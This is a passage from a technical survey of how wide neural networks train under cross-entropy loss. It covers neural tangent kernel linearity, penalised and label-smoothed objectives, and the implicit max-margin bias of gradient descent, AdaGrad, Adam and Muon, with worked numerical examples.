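A guarantee for "wide enough" networks does not give the time at which a network of ordinary size stops behaving linearly. *Temperature check* (Agarwala, Pennington and colleagues, 2020) estimated this time for softmax with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax and that practitioners usually leave at 1. If $b$ is the inverse temperature, the softmax acts on the scaled logits $Z = bz$.

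The factor $b$ enters the training equation twice, once when the loss gradient passes back through the scaling and once when a change in $z$ becomes a change in $Z$. A linearized network therefore follows the same path for every $b$ if time is measured in units of an effective step size $\tilde\eta = \eta b^2$. In these units, Agarwala and colleagues derived two timescales:

$$\tau_z \propto \frac{\|Z_0\|}{\tilde\eta}, \qquad \tau_{nl} \propto \frac{b}{\tilde\eta}.$$

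By time $\tau_z$, the scaled logits have changed by about their starting size $\|Z_0\|$, and by time $\tau_{nl}$, changes in the kernel have begun to matter. When $b$ is small, the kernel changes before the network has learned much, whereas a network with large $b$ can stay linear throughout training. Chizat and colleagues had described this effect of output scale, mainly for squared loss.

Agarwala and colleagues also tested temperature on full training runs. For a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, which rescales activations within each mini-batch, the best value of $b$ was about 0.01, and all sufficiently large values gave similar but lower accuracy. They expected this pattern because networks with large $b$ are all close to the same linear model. With batch normalization, the best $b$ was about 10, so a strongly nonlinear start is not always better.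 On ImageNet, a much larger image data set, a 50-layer residual network reached 77.37% accuracy with $b = 0.3$, compared with 76.51% for the baseline and 77.17% for label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others.

The initial size of the logits affected how soon learning began but had little effect on final accuracy unless the logits started very large. Networks with different $b$ finished with scaled logits of similar size, so Agarwala and colleagues attributed the differences in accuracy to the path of training, not to the final level of confidence. The best step size was proportional to $1/b$. At that step size, $\tau_{nl}$ is about the same number of steps for every $b$, so well-tuned networks leave the linear regime early. The theory covers only the start of training and does not predict which $b$ is best.

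### Why the approximation fails if training never stops

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that no finite width is enough for unlimited training. Their theorem covers fully connected and residual networks of ReLU units that learn two classes from ordinary 0-or-1 labels, with infinitely small steps. Let $K_t$ be the network's tangent kernel at time $t$, $K_\infty$ the fixed kernel of the infinitely wide network, $N$ the number of training examples and $\lambda_0$ the smallest eigenvalue of $K_\infty$ on the training inputs. Then for some pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

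$$\sup_{t \ge 0}\,\left|K_t(x,x') - K_\infty(x,x')\right| \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_0}{2N^2}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain the width. Under squared loss, by contrast, the left-hand side goes to zero as the network gets wider.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose every entry of the kernel on the training inputs stays within $\lambda_0/(2N^2)$ of its infinite-width value at all times. The kernel has $N^2$ entries, so the smallest eigenvalue of $K_t$ never drops below $\lambda_0/2$.

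Now let $u_i$ be the size of the residual on example $i$, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. The training loss is $-\sum_i \log(1-u_i)$, and the training equation gives

$$\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt} = -u^\top K_t^{\pm}\, u \;\le\; -\frac{\lambda_0}{2}\,\|u\|^2,$$

where $K_t^{\pm}$ is $K_t$ with the sign of each entry flipped if the two examples have different labels, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. If the loss levelled off above zero, the residuals would stay above some positive size and the loss would keep falling at a steady rate until it became negative, which is impossible. The loss therefore goes to zero, and the output on every training input goes to plus or minus infinity.

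A network's output is a finite sum, over the units in the last hidden layer, of each unit's activation times its output weight. If the output grows without limit, so must some unit's activation or some active unit's output weight. The tangent kernel of an input with itself includes the squares of the activations, from the gradients with respect to the output weights, and $2/m$ times the squares of the active units' output weights, from the gradients with respect to the biases. In either case the kernel grows without limit, which contradicts its staying close to a fixed value.

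The bound is small. For the two-example kernel above, $\lambda_0 = 1$ and $N = 2$, so some entry must at some time differ from its infinite-width value by at least $1/8$, where the diagonal entries are 2. With a thousand examples, the bound is $\lambda_0$ divided by two million. A narrow network's kernel may be that far from the infinite-width kernel before training begins, because random starting weights already produce a gap of order $1/\sqrt m$. The theorem matters for wide networks, whose kernels start closer than the bound and must move at least that far away during training. The finite-time guarantee implies that the time this takes grows without limit as the network gets wider.

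Yu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two experiments on fully connected networks. In the first, they placed six points evenly around a circle, with alternating labels, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data). The outputs at all six points kept growing, and the kernel kept moving further from its starting shape. In the second, they trained a four-layer network of width 500 for 100,000 epochs to separate odd from even handwritten digits. The kernel values they tracked at three inputs kept rising.

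These runs suggest that the kernel grows to infinity, but Yu and colleagues did not prove this. They proved only that the kernel cannot stay in the band forever. Once it leaves, the lower limit on its eigenvalues and the growth of the outputs are no longer guaranteed. They also leave open how fast the kernel diverges, so the theorem gives no estimate of how long a network of a given width can train before the linear approximation fails. Their conclusion that tangent kernel theory does not apply to classification is therefore too broad, since their proof rules it out only for unlimited training with 0-or-1 labels and no penalty.

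### Objectives with a finite minimum

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* proves that the linear approximation holds for all time after either of two changes to the training objective. One is a penalty on the distance from the starting parameters:

$$\mathcal L_\beta(\theta) = \mathcal L(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2 .$$

With any $\beta > 0$, the theorem needs only that the loss is convex in the logits and that its gradient with respect to them is bounded. Cross-entropy meets both conditions, even with 0-or-1 labels. With high probability over the starting weights, there is then a constant $C$ such that, for every input $x$ in a bounded region and every time $t$,

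$$\left\|f_t(x) - f_t^{\text{lin}}(x)\right\| \;\le\; C\,\frac{(\log m)^c}{\sqrt m}.$$

The proof bounds the curvature of the penalised loss from below. The penalty adds $\beta$ to the curvature in every direction, the convex loss contributes no negative curvature, and the network's nonlinearity contributes a term that shrinks with width. In a wide enough network, the curvature is therefore at least $\beta/2$ everywhere near the initial parameters. The gradient then decays exponentially, and the parameters move a total distance of at most order $1/\beta$. For small $\beta$, the constant $C$ grows roughly as $1/\beta^3$. Since the bound on the gap for a fixed training time $T$ grows as $T^3$, a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives about the same bound as stopping training at a time of order $1/\beta$.

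The other change is to give every class a positive target probability, as label smoothing does. The approximation then holds for all time without a penalty. With two classes and targets of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, the loss is lowest at a logit of $\log 19$, about 2.94, and the residual pushes the logit back down if it goes higher.

The proof for this case requires the squared gradient to be at least $2\mu$ times the gap between the loss and its minimum, for some positive $\mu$. Squared loss always meets this condition, but cross-entropy with 0-or-1 labels does not. At a logit of 10 on a positive example, the logistic loss is about 0.000045 and its squared gradient is about 0.000000002, and their ratio keeps falling as the logit grows. Positive targets ensure a positive $\mu$, but the proof's value, $\frac12 e^{-L_0/p}$, can be extremely small. Here $L_0$ is an upper limit on the total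 starting loss and $p$ is the smallest target probability. For 100 examples with outputs that start at zero and targets of 0.95 and 0.05, $L_0$ is about 69 and $\mu$ is about $\frac12 e^{-1386}$. The required width grows as $1/\mu$, so the theorem does not apply to any network that anyone could build, although the linear approximation may hold in much narrower ones.

For ordinary softmax without a penalty, the theorem covers the probabilities and the differences between logits, but not the logits themselves. Agarwala and colleagues had shown that in a linearized network with the infinite-width kernel, the sum of the logits at each input never changes, because the residuals add up to zero across classes. In a real network that sum can drift slowly. The loss does not correct this drift, which has no effect on the probabilities.

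| Training objective | Logits at the minimum | Does a wide network stay close to its linearized version? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | Finite | Yes, for all time |
| Cross-entropy, 0-or-1 labels, no penalty | Infinite | Up to any fixed time, but not for all time |
| Cross-entropy, penalty on distance from the start | Finite | Yes, for all time |
| Cross-entropy, every class has positive target probability | Finite | Yes, for all time |

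These results are consistent with the theorem of Yu and colleagues, which covers different objectives. Their proof depends on a loss that reaches zero only at infinite logits, and they extend it only to other convex losses that always push the output toward the correct label. With a smoothed target or a penalised objective, that push stops at a finite logit, so the kernel can stay near its starting value.

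*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* repeats the odd-or-even digit experiment with all three versions of cross-entropy. With 0-or-1 labels and no penalty, the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.01$, it stayed almost constant, even at a fairly small width. With label smoothing, it settled at a finite value clearly different from its starting value, as expected if the width was too small for such a tiny $\mu$. The experiment tracks the kernel at three inputs and does not test whether the penalised network classifies better or worse.

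Neither condition describes how people usually train classifiers. The theorem does not cover ordinary weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero rather than towards their starting values. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari showed that, in the infinite-width limit, prolonged training with weight decay shrinks the network's output to zero everywhere. Repeated inputs with conflicting labels can give every class a positive target when there are two classes, but rarely when there are thousands. A context that occurs ten times in a language model's training text has at most ten different next tokens, so almost every token in the vocabulary has an observed frequency of zero, and the model can keep lowering the logits of those tokens.

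### How the trained network depends on its starting weights

Whichever loss supplies the residuals, the parameter changes in a linearized network stay within the span of the training features, so the outputs on the training inputs determine the output at any new input:

$$f_t(x) = k(x)K^{-1}f_t + \left[\,f_0(x) - k(x)K^{-1}f_0\,\right].$$

The bracketed term is left over from initialization and is the same as under squared loss. This holds throughout training, with or without the penalty on distance from initialization, and the loss affects only the training outputs $f_t$.

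With smoothed labels and no penalty, each training output ends at the logit of its target, whatever the starting weights. For targets of 0.95 and 0.05, these logits are 2.94 and $-2.94$, and the formula then gives exactly the function that squared loss would reach with targets of $\pm 2.94$. The squared-loss result about initialization therefore applies in full to this form of cross-entropy, as long as the network stays close to its linearized version. In a strictly linear model, the result for an optimizer with a constant matrix $D$ also applies, because its endpoint depends only on the final training outputs. The theorem about wide networks, however, covers only gradient descent with very small steps.

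With a penalty, the training outputs themselves depend on where they started. They solve the equation

$$f_\infty + \frac{1}{\beta}K\,(\sigma(f_\infty) - y) = f_0,$$

which has exactly one solution but no general closed form. Agarwala and colleagues had already written down an equation of this kind in 2020 for linearized networks. They solved it approximately for networks that start at zero, when the penalty is very strong or very weak. Under a strong penalty, the solution is the same as after a single step of gradient descent. Under a weak one, a few training examples can dominate it. The 2026 theorem adds that real networks of sufficient width end up close to the solution.

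The initial output can affect the final output much more under cross-entropy than under squared loss. For one positive example with kernel 1 and $\beta = 0.01$, starting outputs of $-1$, 0 and 1 lead to final outputs of 3.14, 3.36 and 3.62, so about a quarter of the initial difference remains after training. Under squared loss with target 1 and the same penalty, only 1% remains. Cross-entropy has little curvature once the network is confident, so even a weak penalty pulls the output back towards its starting value.

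*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* estimates how much trained networks differ from one another without training any. It draws random starting outputs and solves a nonlinear equation for the trained predictions that each one leads to. In a one-dimensional problem with three classes, the resulting sample closely matched an ensemble of wide networks trained from different starting weights. Unlike under squared loss, the distribution of predictions is generally not Gaussian, and averaging over many networks does not exactly remove the effect of initialization, because the equation is nonlinear.

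With 0-or-1 labels and no penalty, the leftover from the starting weights stays fixed while the training outputs grow. In the two-weight model with training features $(2,1)$, suppose the example is positive and the weights start at either $(0,0)$ or $(1,-2)$. When the training output reaches 5, the outputs at the test input $(1,0)$ are 2 and 3, just as under squared loss. When it reaches 10, they are 4 and 5. The difference is still 1, but it is smaller relative to the outputs. This relative decrease is very slow, because the training output takes about 30 units of time to reach 5 and about 4,400 to reach 10.

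## Which solution each loss leads to, and how long that takes

On a linear model, gradient descent under squared loss converges to the exact fit nearest its starting weights. Under logistic loss, if the model can separate the two classes, the weights keep growing. Their direction converges, but so slowly that it can still be far from its limit when training ends.

### The two-weight example under logistic loss

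In the two-weight model with one positive training example whose features are $(2,1)$, gradient descent from $(1,-2)$ moves along the line $(1,-2) + s(2,1)$ under either loss. The training output is $5s$, and the output at the test input $(1,0)$ is $1 + 2s$, where the 1 comes from the starting weights. Under squared loss with target 5, $s$ converges to 1, while under logistic loss it grows without bound.

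When the training loss reaches $10^{-5}$, the training output is 11.5 and the test output is 5.6, of which the initialization contributes 18%. At a training loss of $10^{-100}$, the training output is 230 and the initialization contributes about 1% of the test output. With very small steps, training takes about 20,000 units of time to reach a loss of $10^{-5}$ and about $2 \times 10^{99}$ to reach $10^{-100}$.

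AdaGrad gives both weights equal steps here, so it moves along $(1,1)$ instead. Once each weight has increased by $s$, the training output is $3s$ from either starting point, while the test output is $s$ from a start at zero and $1 + s$ from a start at $(1,-2)$.

| Optimizer and start | Test output at loss $10^{-5}$ | Test output at loss $10^{-100}$ | Test output ÷ training output, in the limit |
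|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 4.6 | 92.1 | 0.40 |
| Gradient descent from (1, −2) | 5.6 | 93.1 | 0.40 |
| AdaGrad from (0, 0) | 3.8 | 76.8 | 0.33 |
| AdaGrad from (1, −2) | 4.8 | 77.8 | 0.33 |

In this example, the gap between the two starts stays at 1 as the outputs grow, so the effect of initialization fades relative to the outputs. The effect of the optimizer persists because the gap between the two optimizers grows with the outputs, and AdaGrad's test output from a zero start is always one sixth below that of gradient descent. Neither result holds in general. For example, initialization can have a lasting effect when AdaGrad is used on larger data sets or when the model learns features.

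Even where the effect fades, it can determine the predicted class for a very long time. At the input $(-1, 2.1)$, gradient descent from zero gives a positive output from the first step. With gradient descent from $(1,-2)$, the output starts at $-5.2$, rises by only 0.1 for each unit of $s$, and stays negative until the training loss has fallen to about $10^{-113}$.

### Minimum norm and maximum margin

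Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where the weights go when there are many examples. The theorem covers linear models, data that some linear model separates, losses with an exponential tail such as the logistic loss, any starting weights, and any step size below a fixed limit. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

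where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set and $\hat w$ is the solution of

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{ for every training example } n,$$

with labels $y_n = \pm 1$. This $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin classifier. If the weights are scaled so that the smallest $y_n\,w\cdot x_n$ is 1, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example is $1/\|w\|$, and the smallest weights give the largest distance.

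Training from zero with squared loss and targets $\pm 1$ solves the same problem as training with logistic loss, except that every output must be exactly 1 in size instead of at least 1.

Squared loss requires each output to equal its target, and a second training example with features $(3,1)$ and a positive label shows how much this can matter. With both targets at 1, the only squared-loss solution is $(0,1)$, because the two examples differ only in their first feature and must get the same output. Under logistic loss, gradient descent heads in the maximum-margin direction, $(2,1)$, which gives the second example the larger output. The squared-loss solution classifies the new input $(-1, 1.5)$ as positive, while the maximum-margin solution classifies it as negative.

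When there are as many examples as parameters and only one exact fit, the choice of optimizer doesn't affect where training ends under squared loss. It still matters under cross-entropy, here the logistic loss, because many directions separate the data. For example, an optimizer that keeps the largest single weight small, instead of the length of the weight vector, heads for $(1,1)$ and classifies $(-1,1.5)$ as positive.

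### Why the direction settles so slowly

When $z$, an example's output multiplied by its label, is large, the logistic residual on that example is close to $e^{-z}$. If two examples have $z$ values of 10 and 14, the first has a residual $e^4$, or about 55, times as large as the second. Once the weights have grown in the same direction until the values are 50 and 70, the ratio is nearly 500 million. Nearly all of the gradient then comes from the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors.

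The weights grow without limit, so their initial values and the early gradients make up a shrinking share of them. In the limit, the weight vector points along a sum of support vectors, each multiplied by its label and a non-negative coefficient. This property and the margin constraints together characterise the maximum-margin classifier. The full proof must also show that the direction converges, which Soudry and colleagues do by bounding the remainder $\rho(t)$.

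The logarithm comes from the same exponential. As with a single training example, a support vector's output grows like $\log t$. The remainder $\rho(t)$, which contains the effect of the starting weights, does not shrink, and it matters less over time only because $\hat w\log t$ grows. The error in the direction therefore falls as $1/\log t$, while the training loss falls as $1/t$. Halving the error in the direction requires squaring the number of training steps. If reaching some error takes a thousand steps, reaching half that error takes about a million, and a quarter of it about a trillion.

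On separable data, the classifier that training leads to depends only on the tail of the loss. The exponential loss $e^{-z}$ and the logistic loss therefore lead to the same classifier, although they treat misclassified examples very differently. According to Soudry and colleagues, losses with polynomial tails do not lead to the maximum-margin solution. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) shows that exponential tails give the best convergence rate among the tails it analyses. The slow convergence thus comes from using gradient descent with a fixed step size, and dividing the gradient by the loss speeds it up considerably.

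The theorem extends to softmax cross-entropy with more than two classes. For almost all separable data sets, the weights of the $K$ classes converge in direction to the solution that minimises their total squared length while keeping the correct logit at least 1 above every other logit.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy for 4,000 epochs. Training error reached zero by epoch 2,000, and training loss fell to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ by the end. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer rose from 20.3 to 27.5 and validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts this rise in loss if the maximum-margin classifier gets some validation examples wrong, because the loss on those examples grows in proportion to $\log t$. The fall in error in a single network is too small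 to show that the margin was still improving. The theorem applies to a deep network only if a single layer is being trained and, after some point, no ReLU unit switches on or off for any training example.

### When the two solutions coincide

The minimum-norm and maximum-margin solutions are the same when every training example is a support vector. With $\Phi$ as the matrix of training features and $K = \Phi\Phi^\top$, the minimum-norm fit to the labels is $\Phi^\top c$, where $c = K^{-1}y$. The maximum-margin classifier needs coefficients that never have the opposite sign to their labels. The two coincide exactly when

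$$y_i\,(K^{-1}y)_i \ge 0 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

For the examples $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$, $c = (3,-2)$, so the condition fails. The second coefficient is negative because squared loss has to pull the second output down to 1, whereas logistic loss never pulls a correct output down.

If the training inputs are all at right angles to one another, $K$ is diagonal and the condition always holds. Random inputs in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. *Classification vs Regression in Overparameterized Regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) proves for Gaussian features that, with enough overparameterization, all training points become support vectors and the two solutions are identical. *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis, 2021) extends the result to cross-entropy with many classes, for data from Gaussian mixtures and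 from a multinomial logistic model.

"Enough" means considerably more dimensions than examples. With $n$ examples whose $d$ features are independent and equally variable, the diagonal entries of $K$ are about $d$ and the others are random numbers of size about $\sqrt d$. The other examples together contribute a random amount of relative size $\sqrt{n/d}$ to each coefficient. All $n$ coefficients keep their signs only if $d$ is about $2n\log n$ or more, which is roughly 14,000 for a thousand examples. A wide network has millions of tangent features, but they are far from independent, and near-duplicate examples make the condition harder to meet.

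When the condition holds because the inputs are exactly orthogonal and equally long, the slow rate does no harm either. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, started at zero, then gives every example equal weight, so its solution has the right direction from the first step. In such cases, a squared-loss analysis gives the correct classifier for cross-entropy trained by gradient descent from zero.

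### Initialization scale against training accuracy

Soudry and colleagues proved that the initialization does not affect the final direction, while Chizat and colleagues found that a large initialization scale makes training lazy under either loss. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, reconciled these results by analyzing how small the loss has to become before the scale stops mattering.

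Their model is a diagonal linear network of depth $D$ with output $\sum_i (u_i^D - v_i^D)\,x_i$. This is a linear function with weights $w_i = u_i^D - v_i^D$, but the trained parameters are $u$ and $v$. Every $u_i$ and $v_i$ starts at the same value $\alpha$. The output therefore starts at zero for any $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ controls only how lazily the network trains.

For $D = 2$ the mechanism fits in a few lines. Let $A_i$ be the negative gradient with respect to $w_i$, added up over training. With very small steps, $u_i = \alpha e^{2A_i}$ and $v_i = \alpha e^{-2A_i}$, and so

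$$w_i = 2\alpha^2 \sinh(4A_i).$$

While the weights are small compared with $\alpha^2$, the hyperbolic sine is almost linear, so the weights are roughly proportional to the accumulated gradients, as in an ordinary linear model. Training then favours solutions with a small $\ell_2$ norm (Euclidean length). Once the weights are large compared with $\alpha^2$, the hyperbolic sine is almost exponential, so the weights with the largest accumulated gradients outgrow the rest. Training then favours sparse solutions with a small $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values).

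Under squared loss the weights stop growing, so $\alpha$ settles permanently where the network ends between the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ solutions. Under an exponential-tailed loss they grow for ever, and the network eventually leaves the lazy regime for any $\alpha$. To reach a loss $\varepsilon$, the outputs have to be about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so the departure comes when $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ is comparable to $\alpha^2$. Moroshko and colleagues proved the general version for the exponential loss: as $\alpha$ grows, the boundary of the lazy regime lies at

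$$\varepsilon = \exp\!\left(-\Theta(\alpha^D)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to constant factors".

The single training example $(2,1)$ shows the size of the effect. The $\ell_2$ solution gives the first weight twice the size of the second, and the $\ell_1$ solution puts everything on the first. Solving the equation above for $D=2$ gives these ratios of the first weight to the second:

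| Initial scale $\alpha$ | Squared loss with target 1, after training | Exponential loss at $10^{-5}$ | Exponential loss at $10^{-100}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 107 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.7 | 10.6 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.05 |

With $\alpha = 10$, the network is still within 3% of the lazy ratio at a loss of $10^{-100}$. At a loss of $10^{-5}$, the scale $\alpha$ determines which solution training with the exponential loss has reached, much as it does with squared loss.

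The result therefore depends on the order of the limits. If $\alpha$ goes to infinity at a fixed training time, and training time then grows, the network ends at the $\ell_2$ maximum-margin classifier. If training time goes to infinity first, and $\alpha$ then grows, it ends at a sparse one. Under squared loss both orders give the same answer, because a large enough $\alpha$ keeps the network close to its linearized version throughout training.

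Between the two extremes, Moroshko and colleagues let $\alpha$ grow as the loss $\varepsilon$ falls, with $\alpha^D/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ tending to a constant $\mu$. The network then maximises the margin with respect to a penalty that changes from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_1$ as $\mu$ falls from infinity to zero. Squared-loss training ends at a solution that minimises the same penalty, with $\mu = \alpha^D$. Varying $\mu$ gives a path of solutions, and exponential-loss training moves the network along this path as the loss falls, whereas under squared loss $\alpha$ alone determines the position on it. The proof assumes that examples that are not support vectors at the end stay clear of the margin throughout late training. When the support vectors changed during a simulation, the network left the predicted path.

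Moroshko and colleagues ran simulations on three examples with three features each. With $D = 2$ and $\alpha = 100$, the network began to leave the $\ell_2$ solution at a loss of about $10^{-8700}$ and came close to the $\ell_1$ solution at about $10^{-4{,}000{,}000}$. With $\alpha = 1$, it came close to the $\ell_1$ solution at about $10^{-434}$, which is smaller than any positive number that standard double-precision arithmetic can store. They could reach such values only by dividing the gradient by the loss. With a smaller $\alpha$ or a deeper network, the loss doesn't have to be as small, but a very small $\alpha$ slows the start of training because the network has to move away from zero, where the gradient vanishes.

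These networks are far simpler than real ones, so the exact exponents may not carry over. But the simulations show that a result can hold "whatever the start" in the limit and still be useless as a guide to any run a computer can complete.

In some models, initialization affects the solution even in the limit. In one of the simulations, several classifiers had the same maximum $\ell_1$ margin, and $\alpha$ determined which of them the network approached. For deeper networks, the margin problem is not convex, and theory guarantees only that training approaches a stationary point of that problem. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* that a deep linear model trained with cross-entropy can have several locally optimal endpoints, and that neural collapse, in which the class means are equally spaced, is not always the best of them.

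### Which limits depend on the start and the step size

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, compared the two kinds of loss across optimizers for linear models. One family they studied, steepest descent, moves at each step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length, where a chosen norm defines length. With the $\ell_2$ norm this is gradient descent. With the $\ell_1$ norm it changes only the weight with the largest gradient. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a step by its largest change to any weight, it moves every weight by the same amount.

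Under squared loss, steepest descent does not always end at the exact fit nearest the start, even when distance is measured in its own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues showed this with two training examples and the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm, where the endpoint changed with the step size and was not the nearest fit even for infinitely small steps. They also proved that under the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm reaches the maximum margin for that norm, from any start and with any sufficiently small step size.

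The proof compares how fast the margin and the weights grow. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin that weights of norm 1 can achieve. On separable data, the gradient's size in the matching dual norm is always at least $\gamma$ times the loss, so a small step of length $\eta$ lowers the logarithm of the loss by about $\eta\gamma$. After steps of total length $S$, the smallest output is at least about $\gamma S$, while the norm of the weights is at most $S$ plus its starting value, so their ratio approaches the maximum, $\gamma$, as $S$ grows.

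| Method | Squared loss: the exact fit reached | Exponential loss: the limiting direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Nearest to the start, for any step size that converges | Maximum $\ell_2$ margin, for any start and small steps |
| Steepest descent in another norm | Can depend on the start and the step size, with no general description | Maximum margin in that norm, for any start and small steps |
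| AdaGrad | Can depend on the start and the step size | Can depend on the start and the step size |
| Gradient descent on a factorized matrix | Depends on the start and the step size | A stationary point of a margin problem that contains neither |

The last row concerns a model whose weight matrix is a product of two trained matrices. Its exponential-loss result assumes that the weights and the gradients settle into fixed directions. Except with AdaGrad, cross-entropy-like losses have simpler limits than squared loss. Squared-loss theory therefore tends to overstate how much the starting point affects the very end of training, but simulations by Moroshko and colleagues show why the end can be a poor guide to what happens earlier.

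AdaGrad is the exception because its step sizes stop changing. Gradients on separable data shrink roughly as $1/t$, so their squares add up to a finite total. Qian and Qian (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data*, proved that each parameter's scaling factor settles at a positive value $h_i$, and that the weights then converge in direction to the solution of

$$\min_w \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{h_i} \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_n\,w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } n.$$

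Under squared loss, an optimizer with a constant matrix finds the exact fit that minimises the same weighted length. The $h_i$ come mostly from the large early gradients, which depend on the starting weights and the step size. AdaGrad's limit can therefore depend on initialization even where gradient descent's does not.

With one training direction, the ratio of the $h_i$ depends only on the features, so the starting point doesn't affect the final direction in the two-weight example. Qian and Qian found that AdaGrad in this case ends along $(1,1)$ for any input direction with two positive features. If the input direction crosses the vertical axis, the final direction jumps to $(-1,1)$, so a tiny rotation of the data can turn the classifier by 90 degrees. On some data sets, the optimizer doesn't affect the final direction. For the positive examples $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$, any choice of $h_i$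 leads to $(1,1)$, as does gradient descent.

### Adam, Muon and the cost of small constants

Early gradients fade from Adam's running average but remain in AdaGrad's sum. Adam adds a small constant, usually $10^{-8}$, to the denominator to avoid division by zero. Without this constant, every weight takes a step of about the same size however small the gradient is. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam without the constant reaches the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin in linear logistic regression. In the two-weight example, the direction $(1,1)$ attains that margin.

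Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved the same for softmax cross-entropy with any number of classes, if the step size shrinks over time and no gradient entry is zero at the start. The gap to the best margin falls as $t^{-1/3}$ for Adam and as $t^{-1/2}$ for sign descent, which steps by the sign of each gradient entry. Both rates are much faster than the $1/\log t$ of gradient descent, whose steps shrink along with the gradient.

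The constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's denominator changes the theoretical limit. Once the gradients are much smaller than $\epsilon$, the denominator is almost fixed and Adam's updates become proportional to the gradient, so the weights eventually approach the direction that maximizes the $\ell_2$ margin. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long this takes when $\epsilon$ is constant and step sizes decay as $t^{-a}$.

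For $a$ between $\frac13$ and 1, the updates turn into gradient steps after on the order of $(\log(1/\epsilon))^{1/(1-a)}$ iterations, when the classifier still has almost the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin. Getting within a given distance of the maximum $\ell_2$ margin takes a number of iterations that grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$. When $a = 1$, the number of iterations before the updates turn into gradient steps grows as a power of $1/\epsilon$, and the number needed to get near the maximum $\ell_2$ margin grows exponentially in a power of $1/\epsilon$.

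The second stage is long because the weights have grown to a norm of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Turning them noticeably requires movement of about that size, and on separable data the distance covered by gradient steps grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. Fan and Szepesvári tested this on eight synthetic data sets with 64 examples in 128 dimensions. With $\epsilon = 10^{-11}$, 83% of the distance from the $\ell_\infty$ solution to the $\ell_2$ margin remained when the updates had become almost pure gradient steps. For ordinary values of $\epsilon$, the theorem about Adam's first stage is therefore the more useful description of a trained linear classifier.

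Those results assume that each step uses the full data set. Mini-batches do not change the solution that gradient descent reaches under squared loss, but they can change the one that Adam reaches under logistic loss. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, processing one example at a time, converges to the $\ell_2$ maximum-margin solution instead of the $\ell_\infty$ one. Signum, which steps by the sign of its averaged gradient, still converges to the $\ell_\infty$ maximum-margin solution at any batch size.

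Muon, an optimizer used for language models, treats each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches different directions by different factors, called its singular values. Idealized Muon keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Fan and colleagues proved that, under cross-entropy, steepest descent in this norm without momentum maximises the spectral-norm margin.

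Practical Muon approximates that operation by dividing the gradient by its norm plus a constant of $10^{-7}$, then applying a polynomial five times. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that these shortcuts change the limit for linear classifiers with two classes, trained on the full data set with small steps. As the gradient shrinks, the constant dominates the denominator and the input to the polynomial goes to zero. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, so the update becomes approximately a multiple of the gradient. The remaining errors add up to a finite total, so Muon stays within a fixed distance of gradient descent and approaches the same $\ell_2$ margin.

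Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the matrix version of the two-weight example, a single training input with 2 and 1 on its diagonal. Gradient descent gives diagonal weights in the ratio 2, and idealized Muon gives a ratio of 1. In runs of 500,000 updates, practical Muon moved towards 2, and did so sooner with a larger constant. Without the constant, five applications of the standard polynomial make the ratio settle between 5/9 and 3/4 rather than at 1, so it maximises neither margin. For a simpler cubic polynomial, Wu and colleagues kept the constant and recovered the spectral margin by letting the number of applications grow with the logarithm of training time. Their theorem for practical Muon does not give the time at which the constant begins to dominate, so it does not establish which margin a run of ordinary length will favour.

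## Exactly solvable models in which features are learned

In linear classifiers, the features are fixed. Learning features requires at least two layers of trained weights, and the simplest such network is linear. Exact solutions of its training equations under squared loss have existed since 2013. The first tractable version of these equations for cross-entropy with more than two classes dates from 2025.

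### Sigmoid learning curves under squared loss

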